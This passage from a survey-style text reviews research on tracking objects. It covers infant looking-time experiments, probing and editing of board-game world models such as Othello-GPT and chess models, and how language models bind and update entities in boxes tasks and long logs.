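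They confirmed Xu and Carey's timetable with event mapping, where infants succeeded with a ball and a box at eleven and a half months but not at nine and a half. Infants succeeded with event monitoring at seven and a half months, and with event mapping at nine and a half months when the events were extremely simple. In *Object individuation*, Wilcox (1999) used event monitoring to trace success back to four and a half months. Infants could use shape and size at that age, pattern at about seven and a half months, and colour at about eleven and a half.

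Some of these early successes have another explanation. In one of Wilcox's tests, a large ball goes behind a screen too narrow to hide two balls, and a small ball comes out. An infant who looks longer may think there must be two balls but no room for both, or could equally think one ball has shrunk. Xu and Carey's objection to Bower's rabbit applies here too.

Another set of experiments avoids this problem. A block goes behind a wide screen, a ball comes out on the other side and stays in view, and the experimenter lowers the screen to show nothing behind it. Infants between five and a half and nine months look longer at the empty space than they do when a ball went in and a ball came out. They seem to expect the block to still be there, which they would not if they thought it had turned into the ball.

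### Two systems that can disagree

To explain why leaving one object in view makes such a difference, Stavans, Lin, Wu and Baillargeon proposed in 2019 that infants use two cognitive systems. *Infants Can Use Temporary or Scant Categorical Information to Individuate Objects* (Lin, Stavans and colleagues, 2024) sets out this explanation in detail. The object-file system maintains object files like those of Kahneman and colleagues, and counts objects only by categories, such as person or thing, ball or block, behind the screen or beside it. The physical-reasoning system predicts how the event will continue, and also uses finer features, such as size and colour, once the infant has learned that they matter for events of that type.

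Suppose that a twelve-month-old sees two balls of different size, pattern and colour come out alternately from behind a screen:

- The object-file system finds one category, ball, and no sign of two places at once, so it registers one object.
- The physical-reasoning system finds features that do not change by themselves, so it registers two.
- While the event continues, the physical-reasoning system guides the infant's reactions, and the infant responds correctly.
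- When the screen comes down, the event is over, and the infant can store it in memory only if both systems give the same number. They do not, so the infant has no stored event to compare with the new scene.

If one ball stays beside the screen, the object-file system can open a second file, because "beside" and "behind" are different categories. The two systems then agree, and the infant expects a ball behind the screen.

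This account predicts that an infant whose systems disagree will have no expectation at all, rather than hesitate between one object and two. In an experiment by Stavans and colleagues, twelve-month-olds saw two red cups with different patterns come out in turn from behind a screen. They were not surprised when the screen came down to reveal no cup, but infants who had seen the same cup on both sides were. In another experiment, nine-month-olds saw a toy wolf and a ball rise in turn from a box, which then made no sound when someone shook it. These infants were not surprised either, although an infant who was merely unsure whether the box held one toy or two should have expected some noise.

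Xu and Carey's explanation, that infants lack sortals for the objects, does not account well for these results. It also has difficulty explaining why twelve-month-olds who have the sortal "ball" still fail with two very different balls. Lin and colleagues tested another difference between the explanations. If infants need sortals, a category should help only when it describes a lasting kind of thing, but if the object-file system merely needs two different labels, even a temporary label should help.

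In one experiment, 96 infants of about 14 months saw two cylinders that differed only in colour and pattern. In the experimental condition, a hand first placed one cylinder on top of a base and, in a separate event, placed a base on top of the other cylinder, so that one cylinder had been supported and the other had been a support. In the control condition, the cylinders' earlier roles did not differ in this way. Both cylinders then came out in turn from behind a screen, which came down to reveal only one. Infants in the experimental condition looked at the lone cylinder for 24.2 seconds on average, compared with 14.8 seconds for infants who had seen a single cylinder on both sides. In the control condition, the times did not differ reliably (18.4 and 21.5 seconds). In a second experiment, nine-month-olds individuated a block and a cylinder after seeing each in a row of similarly shaped objects.

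The first of these experiments is more like the problem of the two medicine bottles than the others are, because something that had happened earlier to each cylinder helped the infants. But the cylinders looked different, so an infant could use their looks to recall which one had done what, which nobody could do with two identical bottles.

### Novelty, familiarity and features

Critics of the violation-of-expectation method argue that infants may look longer at an event for reasons other than its impossibility. In *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) repeated the drawbridge experiment with 36 infants, who habituated to one of three events: a full swing with no block, a swing that stopped at the block, or a full swing that seemed to pass through the block. All the infants then saw these three events and a fourth, a short swing with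 no block. Bogartz and colleagues attributed the looking times to how familiar or novel each event was to the infant. Cara Cashon and Leslie Cohen reached a similar conclusion that year in a study of eight-month-olds.

The familiarity explanation depends on how much an infant has already seen. Infants tend to prefer what is familiar after a few trials and what is new after more. In a companion article, Bogartz et al. (2000) place this shift somewhere between three and seven trials for infants aged five and a half months. They also cite a finding that infants aged six and a half months prefer the impossible swing after one habituation trial but not after several. An infant still in the first phase would look longer at the full swing because it is familiar, whether or not a box is in the way.

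Two results from the 1985 experiment partly answer this criticism. The infants took about seven trials to habituate, so by the critics' own count most of them should already have preferred the new, shorter swing, although trials in the two studies may not have been equally long. Familiarity with the full swing should also have affected the control infants, who saw the same movements with the box to one side, but it affected only some of them, and only at the start. The critics' experiment still shows that the effect of familiarity can be large enough to look like knowledge of hidden objects.

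Other measures have not ended the dispute. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* (2020) measured pupil widening instead of looking time and found evidence of object permanence only in the 18-month-olds. It also cites Dunn and Bremner's finding that six-month-olds looked longer at violations but also at any new object. The drawbridge result alone is therefore weak evidence for object permanence at five months. Xu and Carey's results are less open to this objection, because their final displays were the same with and without the preceding events, and because the search experiments agree with them.

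Hildebrandt, Lonnemann and Glauer (2020), in *Why Not Just Features?*, accept the looking times but dispute that they show individuation. In five of the six types of experiment they review, the physical-reasoning system by itself predicts what infants expect. In the sixth, infants have no expectation, and the object-file system does not predict this by itself either. They therefore propose to drop object files and suggest that infants learn which patterns of features follow which, much as a neural network can learn to predict the next frame of a video without representing individual objects. Even the two-screen experiment need not involve counting, since two screens with a gap produce a different pattern of edges from one wide screen, and an infant could have learned what usually follows each.

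Defenders of object files can answer that the sixth type of experiment led Stavans and colleagues to propose two systems, and that this account explains why infants fail there and why they succeed again when one object stays in view. Hildebrandt and colleagues attribute the failure to infants' unfamiliarity with that particular change of features. The 2024 cylinder experiment is somewhat hard to reconcile with their view, because the same cylinders came out from behind the same screen in both conditions and only their earlier roles differed. A theory based on features would have to count a past role as part of the present pattern. Hildebrandt and colleagues define features broadly enough to allow this, since they include interactions that unfold over time, but such a broad definition makes the theory hard to refute.

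### Borrowing the method for machines

Researchers can use a video model's prediction error in place of the looking time they measure in infants. Three features of the infant experiments then also apply to tests of video models.

One method uses matched pairs of test films. Suppose a hand puts a bottle into a drawer in the first film and on a shelf in the second, and both films end with identical frames of the drawer open and empty. If the model's error on those frames is higher in the first film, the difference must come from something the model retained from earlier frames.

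That difference could still have a trivial cause, since an empty drawer might surprise the model more after any film in which a hand has just touched the drawer. As with infants who prefer two toys to one, the remedy is to add two films that have the same two beginnings but end with a bottle in the drawer, and to compute the shift from all four. The researchers also need films with a similar hand movement and no bottle, just as Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman needed a control in which the box stood out of the screen's path.

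Separate abilities also need separate tests. The drawbridge and split-screen experiments, for example, don't test numerical identity, because infants who expect two identical ducks behind two screens may not know which duck came out first. The gap between looking and reaching is a reason to test action separately too, by checking whether a robot that registers surprise at the empty drawer would also have gone to the drawer to find the bottle.

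The ages and order in which infants develop these abilities need not apply to machines. A network trained on labelled photographs might distinguish ducks from balls long before it could track either behind a screen, which is roughly the reverse of Xu and Carey's order. Matching a ten-month-old also wouldn't be good enough for a kitchen robot, since an infant of that age can watch a bottle and a ball come out from behind a screen one at a time and not conclude that there are two things behind it.

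## Whether board-game models represent pieces or only positions

Board games are a good place to start looking for objects inside a learned model because the researcher knows the exact state of the game after every move, while the network receives only a written list of moves. Games also let the researcher distinguish between a network that records only what kind of piece is on each square and one that also records which particular piece it is.

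Most of the work concerns Othello, in which two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour, but no disc ever leaves its square.

### Reading and editing the board

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained language models on chess games and concluded from the predicted moves, without looking inside the networks, that the models seemed to keep track of the board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked inside Othello-GPT, a small language model with a vocabulary of 60 "words", one for each square on which a player can place a disc. They trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves,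 with no description of the board or the rules.

Othello-GPT's first choice of next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. Memory of particular games cannot explain this. When the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every training game that began with it, the error rate rose only to 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the latent state whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. Probes with one extra layer were wrong 1.7% of the time at the network's best layer, and about 26% of the time on an untrained network.

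To test whether the network used this information, the researchers edited its latent state partway through a game. They picked a square and adjusted the state in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed. They then compared the network's top predictions for the next move with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. Over 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors per case, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, against 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the edited board, and the edit reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The network could not have memorized the right moves for those boards, because no game in its training data contained them.

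### Why "mine or yours" worked

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes succeed when they label pieces relative to the player about to move instead of by colour. Accuracy rose from about 75% for "black, white or empty" to 99.6% for "mine, yours or empty".

A little algebra explains the difference. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let s be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Then m = c × s is +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Multiplying both sides by s gives:

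c = m × s

Suppose the network stores m and s separately, each in a form that a linear probe can read. The colour c is their product, which no weighted sum of m and s can match in all four cases, though a probe with an extra layer can compute it. A linear probe can still tell which squares are empty, and if it guesses the colour of the rest, it will be right on about three quarters of all squares when the board is half full. The linear colour probes scored close to that.

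As Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) point out in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's. A network that stores the board in these terms can therefore use the same computation for both players. Hazineh and colleagues could read the board this way even from a network with a single layer.

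Editing became simpler with the right labels. Nanda and colleagues added one vector to the latent state to turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", and the errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 per case. They could also erase a disc, which left 0.02 errors. The network had a separate linear record of which discs the latest move had turned over. Nanda and colleagues conclude that researchers can miss a representation by looking for the categories a person would use. For a goal such as "keep the corner black", a designer who searched this network for a simple record of "black" would have missed its record of "yours" and "mine".

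### Other networks, and the rules of the game

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the work with seven language models: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, every model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. With the smaller set of human games, the rate was 3.3% to 13.7%. Predicting two moves in a row was harder, with error rates of 3 to 6% on random games and 22 to 37% on human ones. Earlier training on ordinary text did not generally help and often made the results worse.

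Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear map from one model's latent states to another's, instead of training probes for each square. They report up to 99% accuracy, even without matched examples to learn from, and consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than probes had given. It is good evidence that different networks learn similar structures, but not that they represent individual pieces, since networks that all represented only the contents of squares would match each other just as well.

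In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied how Othello-GPT gets from the board to a move. They tried to describe each neuron by a short rule, such as "this square is empty, the next one is theirs and the one after that is mine". Such rules accounted well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. Switching off the neurons tied to one pattern made the network much worse at predicting moves that were legal because of that pattern. It had a smaller effect on predictions of moves to the same square that were legal for another reason.

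Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, studied how Othello-GPT handles the rules of the game rather than the board. They distinguished three kinds of illegal move: onto an occupied square, onto an empty square where the disc traps no opposing discs, and out of turn. The probability that Othello-GPT gave to illegal moves, averaged over 1,000 games, rose as the game went on but stayed near or below 7%. Linear probes could separate legal from illegal moves and tell the three kinds apart.

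Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the latent state travels at each move:

d_t = ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖₂

Here z_t is the latent state after move t. The detector compares each distance with what is normal at that point in a legal game, and flags a move if the distances are unusually short from then on. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, it scored the illegal move higher 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This rose to about 75% when the researchers first re-expressed the latent state with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each state using a few features from a large learned set. They make no causal claim. Such a detector can reveal a disc in an impossible place, but not a mix-up between two similar pieces that leaves the board legal.

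### What decoding and editing establish

The definition of a world model that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed in 2025 helps to state what these results show. Let α turn the world into the network's input, here a game into its list of moves, and let f₁ be the part of the network that turns this input into a latent state. The researcher chooses a simplified description of the world, φ, which here gives the contents of the 64 squares. The latent state contains this world model if a simple function g, the probe, recovers the description:

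φ(game) = g(f₁(α(game)))

Decoding the board shows that this equation holds to a good approximation. The definition also requires a world model to be "learned", "emergent" and "causal". Disc colours count as "learned" because they are harder to read from the raw input than from the latent state. The record of which squares are occupied does not, because a square is occupied as soon as its name appears in the list of moves. An "emergent" world model must not be easy to read from the output, and the whole board is hard to infer from a set of legal next moves. A "causal" description must predict some aspect of what the network does, and the editing experiments provide evidence that this one does.

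These findings are substantial, but they all concern the φ that the researchers chose. If two games end with the same contents on every square, φ has the same value for both, so the experiments cannot show whether the latent state records a difference between them.

### Discs stay put, knights move

In Othello, the distinction between pieces and positions hardly matters for identity. A disc stays on the square where it was placed, though it may be flipped, so a network that tracks the square also tracks the disc. Othello-GPT tracks discs through changes of colour, but the game never requires it to track one from square to square.

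Chess has pieces that move. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a linear probe for each square with 13 possible answers: empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, report that in chess, too, linear probes work for "mine or yours" but not for "white or black". They report a linear probe score of 0.98 out of 1, even excluding empty squares and pieces still on their starting squares. So the chess networks track pieces that have moved, at least to the extent of representing the right kind of piece on the right square. But White's two knights share one label, so a probe can score perfectly without distinguishing them.

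Legal play rarely requires the distinction. Suppose that a game opens 1. e4 g6 2. Nc3 Bg7 3. Nf3 d6 4. Nd4 Nf6. White's knight from b1 is now on c3 and the knight from g1 is on d4. Either of them can jump to b5 or to e2, and the game could continue in two ways:

| | White's 5th move | Black's reply | White's 6th move | Knight from b1 ends on | Knight from g1 ends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History A | d4 to b5 | castles | c3 to e2 | e2 | b5 |
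| History B | d4 to e2 | castles | c3 to b5 | b5 | e2 |

Histories A and B both end with white knights on b5 and e2 and everything else the same, but the knights have swapped places. Black is to move, and exactly the same continuations are legal after both histories. The rules of chess count A and B as one position when deciding whether a position has occurred three times.

Now suppose that a network learns from games of random legal moves. If Black has L legal moves, the best possible prediction gives each a probability of 1/L, whichever history came before:

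P(next move | A) = P(next move | B) = 1/L

A network that remembers which knight came from b1 cannot do better than one that tracks only the position, so training does not reward remembering the knight's origin. This is the same difference between labelled and unlabelled states as in the three-cups example. In games between people, the route a knight took might be evidence of the player's plans, so remembering the route could help. But this incentive is weak, and it rewards any useful trace of the route, even one that doesn't identify which knight is which.

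Castling comes closest to requiring a network to track individual pieces, because a player may castle only if the king and the rook involved have never moved. If White's two rooks trade corners, the board looks ready for castling, but the move is illegal. But the network only needs to record that the rooks have moved, not which rook is in which corner.

None of these Othello and chess studies trained a probe to recognize an individual piece. Such a probe would have to predict each knight's starting square. Ordinary games would make a poor test, since knights often stay on the side of the board where they started and a probe could do well by guessing from their current positions. Pairs like A and B would remove that clue, because a probe that had only the position would be right only half the time. The probe would also have to do better than an equally simple one trained on the list of moves,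 since the starting squares can be worked out from the moves. An editing experiment would be harder to design, because swapping the two knights' labels should not change which moves are legal. The network would need some other output that depends on the labels, such as the current square of the knight that started on b1.

### Whether the models are coherent

There is also evidence that some of these networks represent even positions less well than the probes suggest. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) first shows that predicting legal moves is weak evidence that a network represents the board. In its example, players drop discs into seven 1,000-disc columns, and any column that isn't full is a legal choice. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will be right in more than 99% of positions.

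"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes two stricter tests. The "compression" test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two lists of moves that lead to the same board. The "distinction" test checks whether it allows different continuations after lists that lead to different boards, though the difference may appear only several moves later. Othello-GPT trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and found practically all of the continuations that distinguish different boards. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00 and found 27% of them, although Li and colleagues had correctly read more than 90% of the board's squares from its internal activations. When the researchers replaced a tenth of each network's moves with other legal moves at random, the network trained on random games still completed 97% of games legally, while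 the one trained on championship games completed only 5%.

So most of a board can be decoded from a network that doesn't treat the same board consistently. The result for random games is still good evidence that one version of Othello-GPT has a coherent model of positions. It isn't evidence that a network would track which knight is which, because the compression test counts A and B as the same state and penalizes a network that predicts different legal moves after them. A network could store that information and still pass the test if it didn't affect the network's predictions.

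*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested which new tasks a trained network learns easily. The researchers gave each Othello board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few examples and checked its answers on new games. If the network had learned to represent games by their boards, it should give the same answer for two games that reach the same board, and often different answers for games that reach different boards. A transformer (the type of network Othello-GPT is) trained to predict moves scored 0.70 on the same-board test and 0.62 on the different-board test, where 1 is perfect. A transformer without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not improved either score.

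This is compatible with the linear probes' accuracy, which took around 100,000 training examples to reach. The network may encode the board in its latent state but not rely on it when learning something new from a few examples. That difference would matter to anyone hoping to teach a network a goal that way.

Vafa and colleagues also found a pattern in the mistakes. The networks tended to give the same answer for different boards that had the same legal next moves. When the researchers trained networks to output the whole board, the incorrect boards often still had the right legal moves. The networks had apparently kept enough of the board to predict the next move and represented the rest less accurately. Histories A and B share every possible continuation, not just the next move. Training would therefore reward a network for keeping the knights apart only if something later in the record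 depended on it, such as a commentator's remark that the knight from b1 has just moved for the fourth time.

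## How language models keep track of things that move

A chess record names a square for every move, but readers of ordinary text often have to work out where things are. If someone in a story puts the keys in a bag and carries the bag to the car, the reader may have to infer that the keys are now in the car. Entity tracking means updating the state of such things as events change them. This is easier in text than in video in one respect, because most things in a text have names and usually keep the same name when they reappear.

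### The boxes task

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, designed a test that many later researchers have used. A text lists what is in each of seven boxes and then describes up to 12 operations, which put a new object into a box, remove an object, or move one from box to box. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains". The table follows three of the boxes through an example that Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*

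| Sentence | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Initial description) | apple | peach | clock, jar |
| Put the watch into Box 1 | apple | peach, watch | clock, jar |
| Remove the jar from Box 2 | apple | peach, watch | clock |
| Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1 | empty | peach, watch, apple | clock |

No sentence lists the final contents of Box 1, so the model has to combine three sentences to get them right.

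Kim and Schuster chose this artificial material because an earlier result was weaker than it looked. In 2021 Belinda Li and others had trained probes on language models that processed text about seven beakers of coloured liquid, and the probes gave the right state for about 75% of the beakers. But most beakers had not changed since the start, and many others were empty after an instruction to drain them. Kim and Schuster found that the probes were right only 3.1% of the time on the 12% of cases that required combining several sentences.

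On the boxes task, GPT-3 mostly repeated the initial contents of each box. The best GPT-3.5 model could follow changes, and was still right more than a quarter of the time after seven operations on the same box. Kim and Schuster suggested that training on large amounts of computer code, in which variables keep changing value, had helped the GPT-3.5 models. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) provided supporting evidence from open models.

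### How a model finds the right item

Before a model can update what is in a box, it needs some link between the box and its contents. This link is an example of binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied it with short texts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They found that the model adds a tag to its representation of each name, and that a person and a country from the same sentence get matching tags. For the k-th pair, with person e and country a, the representations are roughly:

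person: f_E(e) + b_E(k)

country: f_A(a) + b_A(k)

The f terms depend on who or what the sentence mentions, and the b terms depend only on k. To answer a question about Bob, the model searches for the country whose tag matches Bob's.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this by swapping only the tags of the two countries inside LLaMA-30B. Accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.00 for questions about one person and from 1.00 to 0.03 for the other, because the model now gave each person the other's city. When they swapped the people's tags as well, accuracy returned to 0.97 and 0.99. Adding random vectors instead made almost no difference.

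Like Pylyshyn's visual indexes, these tags don't describe what they mark. But a visual index stays with an object as it moves, whereas a tag records where in the text a pair appeared. If Bob later moves to France, a model that relies only on the original tags will get his location wrong.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how a model uses such tags to answer a question. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model gets to "coffee" in two lookups:

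- As it reads, it assigns each character, container and drink a number for its order of appearance. Carla, the cup and coffee all get number two.
- At the word "coffee", it stores copies of Carla's number and the cup's number. These work as an address, and beside them is the drink's own number.
- When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their numbers to the last position before the answer. These copies work as pointers. The model's attention, which lets one position in a text draw on earlier ones, matches the pointers to the address and retrieves "drink two".
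- The model then uses "drink two" as a pointer to retrieve the word "coffee".

An intervention on Llama-3-70B shows the two lookups. Prakash and colleagues ran the model on a second story, in which the characters came in the opposite order and the answer was "tea", and copied the latent state at the last position into the model's run on the original story. When they did this in the last layers, the answer became "tea". When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the answer became "beer", which was not the right answer to either story. At that depth the state held only the pointer "drink one", which the model used to look up the first drink in the original story.

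Prakash and colleagues suggest that this arrangement is useful because a model processes text from left to right. Before it reaches a question, it can store information for later retrieval instead of working out every possible answer in advance.

Order of appearance works poorly in long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, gave nine models lists of up to 20 pairs, such as people and what they love. In the middle of such a list, position alone explained only about 20% of one model's behaviour, and many of its other answers came from neighbouring pairs. The models also used the words, either by looking for the pair that contained the word in the question or by following a pointer straight to the answer word. A formula combining the three methods matched the models' predictions with 95% agreement. Methods that rely on words help less when two things have the same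 name.

### An answer assembled at the last moment

In these binding experiments, the contents of each box stayed the same. Tang and colleagues added changes to test whether a model keeps a running record of all the boxes or works out the contents of one box when asked about it. They studied three open models, Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B (the last number in each name is the size in billions of parameters).

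Two sets of linear probes were trained on the latent state at the last word before the answer. The first set predicted which of the seven boxes, if any, held each object. For objects mentioned in the text, these probes were right less than 30% of the time in CodeLlama-13B, compared with about 12% for guessing. The second set predicted only whether each object was in the box that the question was about, and these probes were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

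This gap exists partly because choosing among eight answers is harder than choosing between two. The 90% is also high partly because most objects are not in the box in question. When the CodeLlama probes did place an object there, they were right 57% of the time. Still, the model clearly has more information about that box than about the others.

The missing record could be somewhere else, such as at the box numbers in earlier sentences. Tang and colleagues probed there too, but only 13% of the objects that their CodeLlama probes placed in a box were really in it. They also tested whether the model, once it has the question, works through the operations one by one in successive layers. If it did, the box's earlier contents should be easiest to read in earlier layers, but they were not. The model seems to gather the relevant sentences all at once.

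### The removal tag

Gathering sentences works well enough when an object is put into a box, because the model can bind the new object to the box as it does in the initial description. Removing an object is harder because the model has to leave out something that the text has already connected with the box.

Tang and colleagues found that the models mark the object as removed. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", probes could read this mark at both "jar" and "2". When the researchers erased it at "jar", CodeLlama-13B again listed the jar among the box's contents, but when they erased it at "2", nothing changed. So the network contains the information that the jar was removed from Box 2, but its answers depend on a cruder mark that records only that the jar was removed.

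The original boxes task could not reveal this, because it never has two objects of the same type. If there is only one jar in the world, removing it from everywhere gives the same answer as removing it from Box 2. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote 300 texts for each of three situations in which the two differ:

- Empty removal: the hat is in Box 3, and the text contains the instruction to remove the hat from Box 0. The hat should still be in Box 3.
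- Shared names: there is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, and someone removes the pill from Box 0. The other pill should still be in Box 3.
- Reintroduction: someone removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0. The peach should be in Box 0.

The table shows how often each model wrongly left the object out, and how many of these failures the researchers could repair by erasing the removal mark at the object's name in whichever layer worked best.

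| Situation | Failures, 13B | Failures, 70B | Repaired, 13B | Repaired, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty removal | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Shared names | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Reintroduction | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The repairs are good evidence that the mark causes most of the failures in the first two rows. Reintroduction also depends on the order of events, since if someone puts a peach in a box and then removes it, the peach should no longer be there. Erasing the mark does not give the model that order, which probably explains the 13B model's low repair rate. The 70B model's 50% rate is based on about three failures.

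Empty removal is the least convincing of the tests, because a person who reads "remove the hat from Box 0" when the only hat is in Box 3 might decide that the writer got the number wrong and that the hat is gone. The shared names don't have this ambiguity, and they resemble the problem of the two medicine bottles. If a robot's model worked this way, a note that someone had thrown out the empty bottle from the kitchen table could remove the full bottle from the model's record of what is in the drawer.

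These are small or older models, and Tang and colleagues mostly ran them without worked examples, which makes the task harder. Without examples, CodeLlama-13B correctly listed everything in a box only 5% of the time after a single change to the box, so the researchers mostly analyzed texts where at least the first object it named was right. Llama-3.1-70B scored 29% without examples but 91% with two. Some of its failures might also disappear with better prompting, and the drop from 62% to 1% on reintroduction shows how much a larger model can improve.

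### Swaps that wait for the question

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, asked the same question about swaps. Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and the text then swaps the contents of R and S. A model could immediately bind R to the sock, or it could keep the original bindings, store the swap separately, and apply it when asked about R.

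Evidence from two Gemma and two Llama models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, favours the second method. When Oh and Demberg replaced the latent state at the full stop after the swap, mainly the answer about one box changed. Replacing it at the last position before the answer had a stronger effect for every box. The word "sock" also contributed to the answer directly from its place in the opening description, with no sign that the model had first attached it to Box R. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, 38 of the 672 attention heads, the units that do the matching, were enough to get 89% of answers right. The full model got them all right, and random sets of 38 heads averaged 34%.

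This is the three-cups problem with names, worked backwards. Let ρ be the swap, written as a rule that exchanges two boxes and leaves the rest alone. Then:

object now in box k = object that started in box ρ(k)

When there are several swaps, the rule for the last one has to be applied first. If people swap R and S and then S and T, a question about T leads back to S and then to R, which held the rabbit at the start, so T now holds the rabbit. Oh and Demberg's main experiments required only one such step. A longer chain takes more steps, and a network has only a fixed number of layers to carry them out before it produces its next word.

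### What nobody asks about

Working out a state only when someone asks about it can be efficient. The model can still attend to the whole text at that point, so it loses nothing by waiting, and it avoids updating six boxes that may never come up. Othello-GPT, by contrast, in effect needs the whole board for every move in its training data, because which moves are legal depends on discs all over the board. This may be why researchers can read the board from that network after each move, while in the boxes task they can read only the box that the question is about.

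Waiting also has disadvantages. Tang and colleagues point out that a model with a running record could look up any box's contents in the same short time, however long the text. Without one, it has to combine every relevant sentence at the end, and shortcuts such as the removal tag can go wrong. If the early part of the text is no longer available, the model may not be able to work out the answer.

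A more serious problem arises when nothing prompts a question about an object. Suppose a household assistant reads three notes: the tablets are in the drawer, someone has emptied the drawer into the blue bag, and the child has taken the blue bag to school. The notes imply that the child has the tablets. But if the assistant works like the models in these experiments, and nothing in the last note prompts a question about the tablets, its latent state may not represent that the child has them. In that case, a probe trained to raise the alarm would detect nothing, and the assistant would have no location to use for a goal that depends on where the tablets are. The designers could have the assistant ask itself where the tablets are after every note. This would probably work for one bottle, but the designers would need to know in advance which things matter.

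A model that correctly answers a question about the state may still take the wrong action. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested two Qwen models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, on moving files, some of which were locked. Messages identified the file whose lock had just changed but not whether it was now open or shut, so the model had to work that out from the history. Writing out reasoning just before each action did the most to prevent commands that violated a lock, and giving the model an accurate table of the locks did not have the same effect. The models' answers about the locks and their actions also depended on different parts of the text. This gap between answering and acting is a little like the one between infants' looking and reaching.

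### Long stories and long logs

Strong language models in 2026 have little trouble tracking things through short texts, but they can still fail on long chains of changes that depend on one another.

*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) argues that the boxes task underestimates how well language models track objects, because it is more like running a program than reading. The paper instead uses short, natural-sounding stories in which characters carry up to four objects between up to four places, and asks where one object ended up. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, both with about 70 billion parameters, were nearly always right, while people's accuracy fell from 87% on the simplest stories to 65% on the hardest ones they saw. Much smaller models also did well when they only had to give the right ending a higher probability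 than a wrong one. A model with 410 million parameters and no special training on code reached roughly human accuracy.

The comparison with people needs some care because the participants had 40 seconds to read a story and then answered from memory, whereas a language model can attend to every word of the story while it answers. Kim and Schuster had already argued that people should be allowed to reread the text in such comparisons. The questions are also about where an object is, not everything that a place contains, and nobody in the stories removes one of two objects with the same name. The results therefore do not show that the problem with removal has been solved.

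How well a model tracks changes depends heavily on whether it can write down its steps. *WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models lists of points that three people gained, lost or gave to one another, and asked for one person's final score. On lists of three to seven changes, the models were right 31.7% of the time on average when they had room for little more than the answer, and 88.0% when they could write out their steps. The best model, GPT-5.2, got 56 of 60 right without written steps and all 60 with them. But on lists of 50 or more changes, no model got more than 10% right without written steps. Some of these failures were due to format, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran over the length limit on every one of the longer lists. The task also requires arithmetic, unlike tracking where a cup is.

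*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models that reason before they answer. The best of them can now handle simple replacement. GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 questions correctly when a text had given a variable 256 old values before the current one. The researchers then wrote warehouse and software-release logs with 2,048 operations, in which items move between 16 slots and the model has to name the item now in a particular slot. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 9 of 40 logs and Claude Opus 4.8 on 18 of 40, though Opus ran out of space before answering on nine of the others. Both were right on all 40 when they were given a list of the current contents instead of the history, so their difficulty was in working out the contents from the history. Each item had its own name or number, which should make the task easier than following identical cups. The results date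 from September 2026, and newer models may do better.

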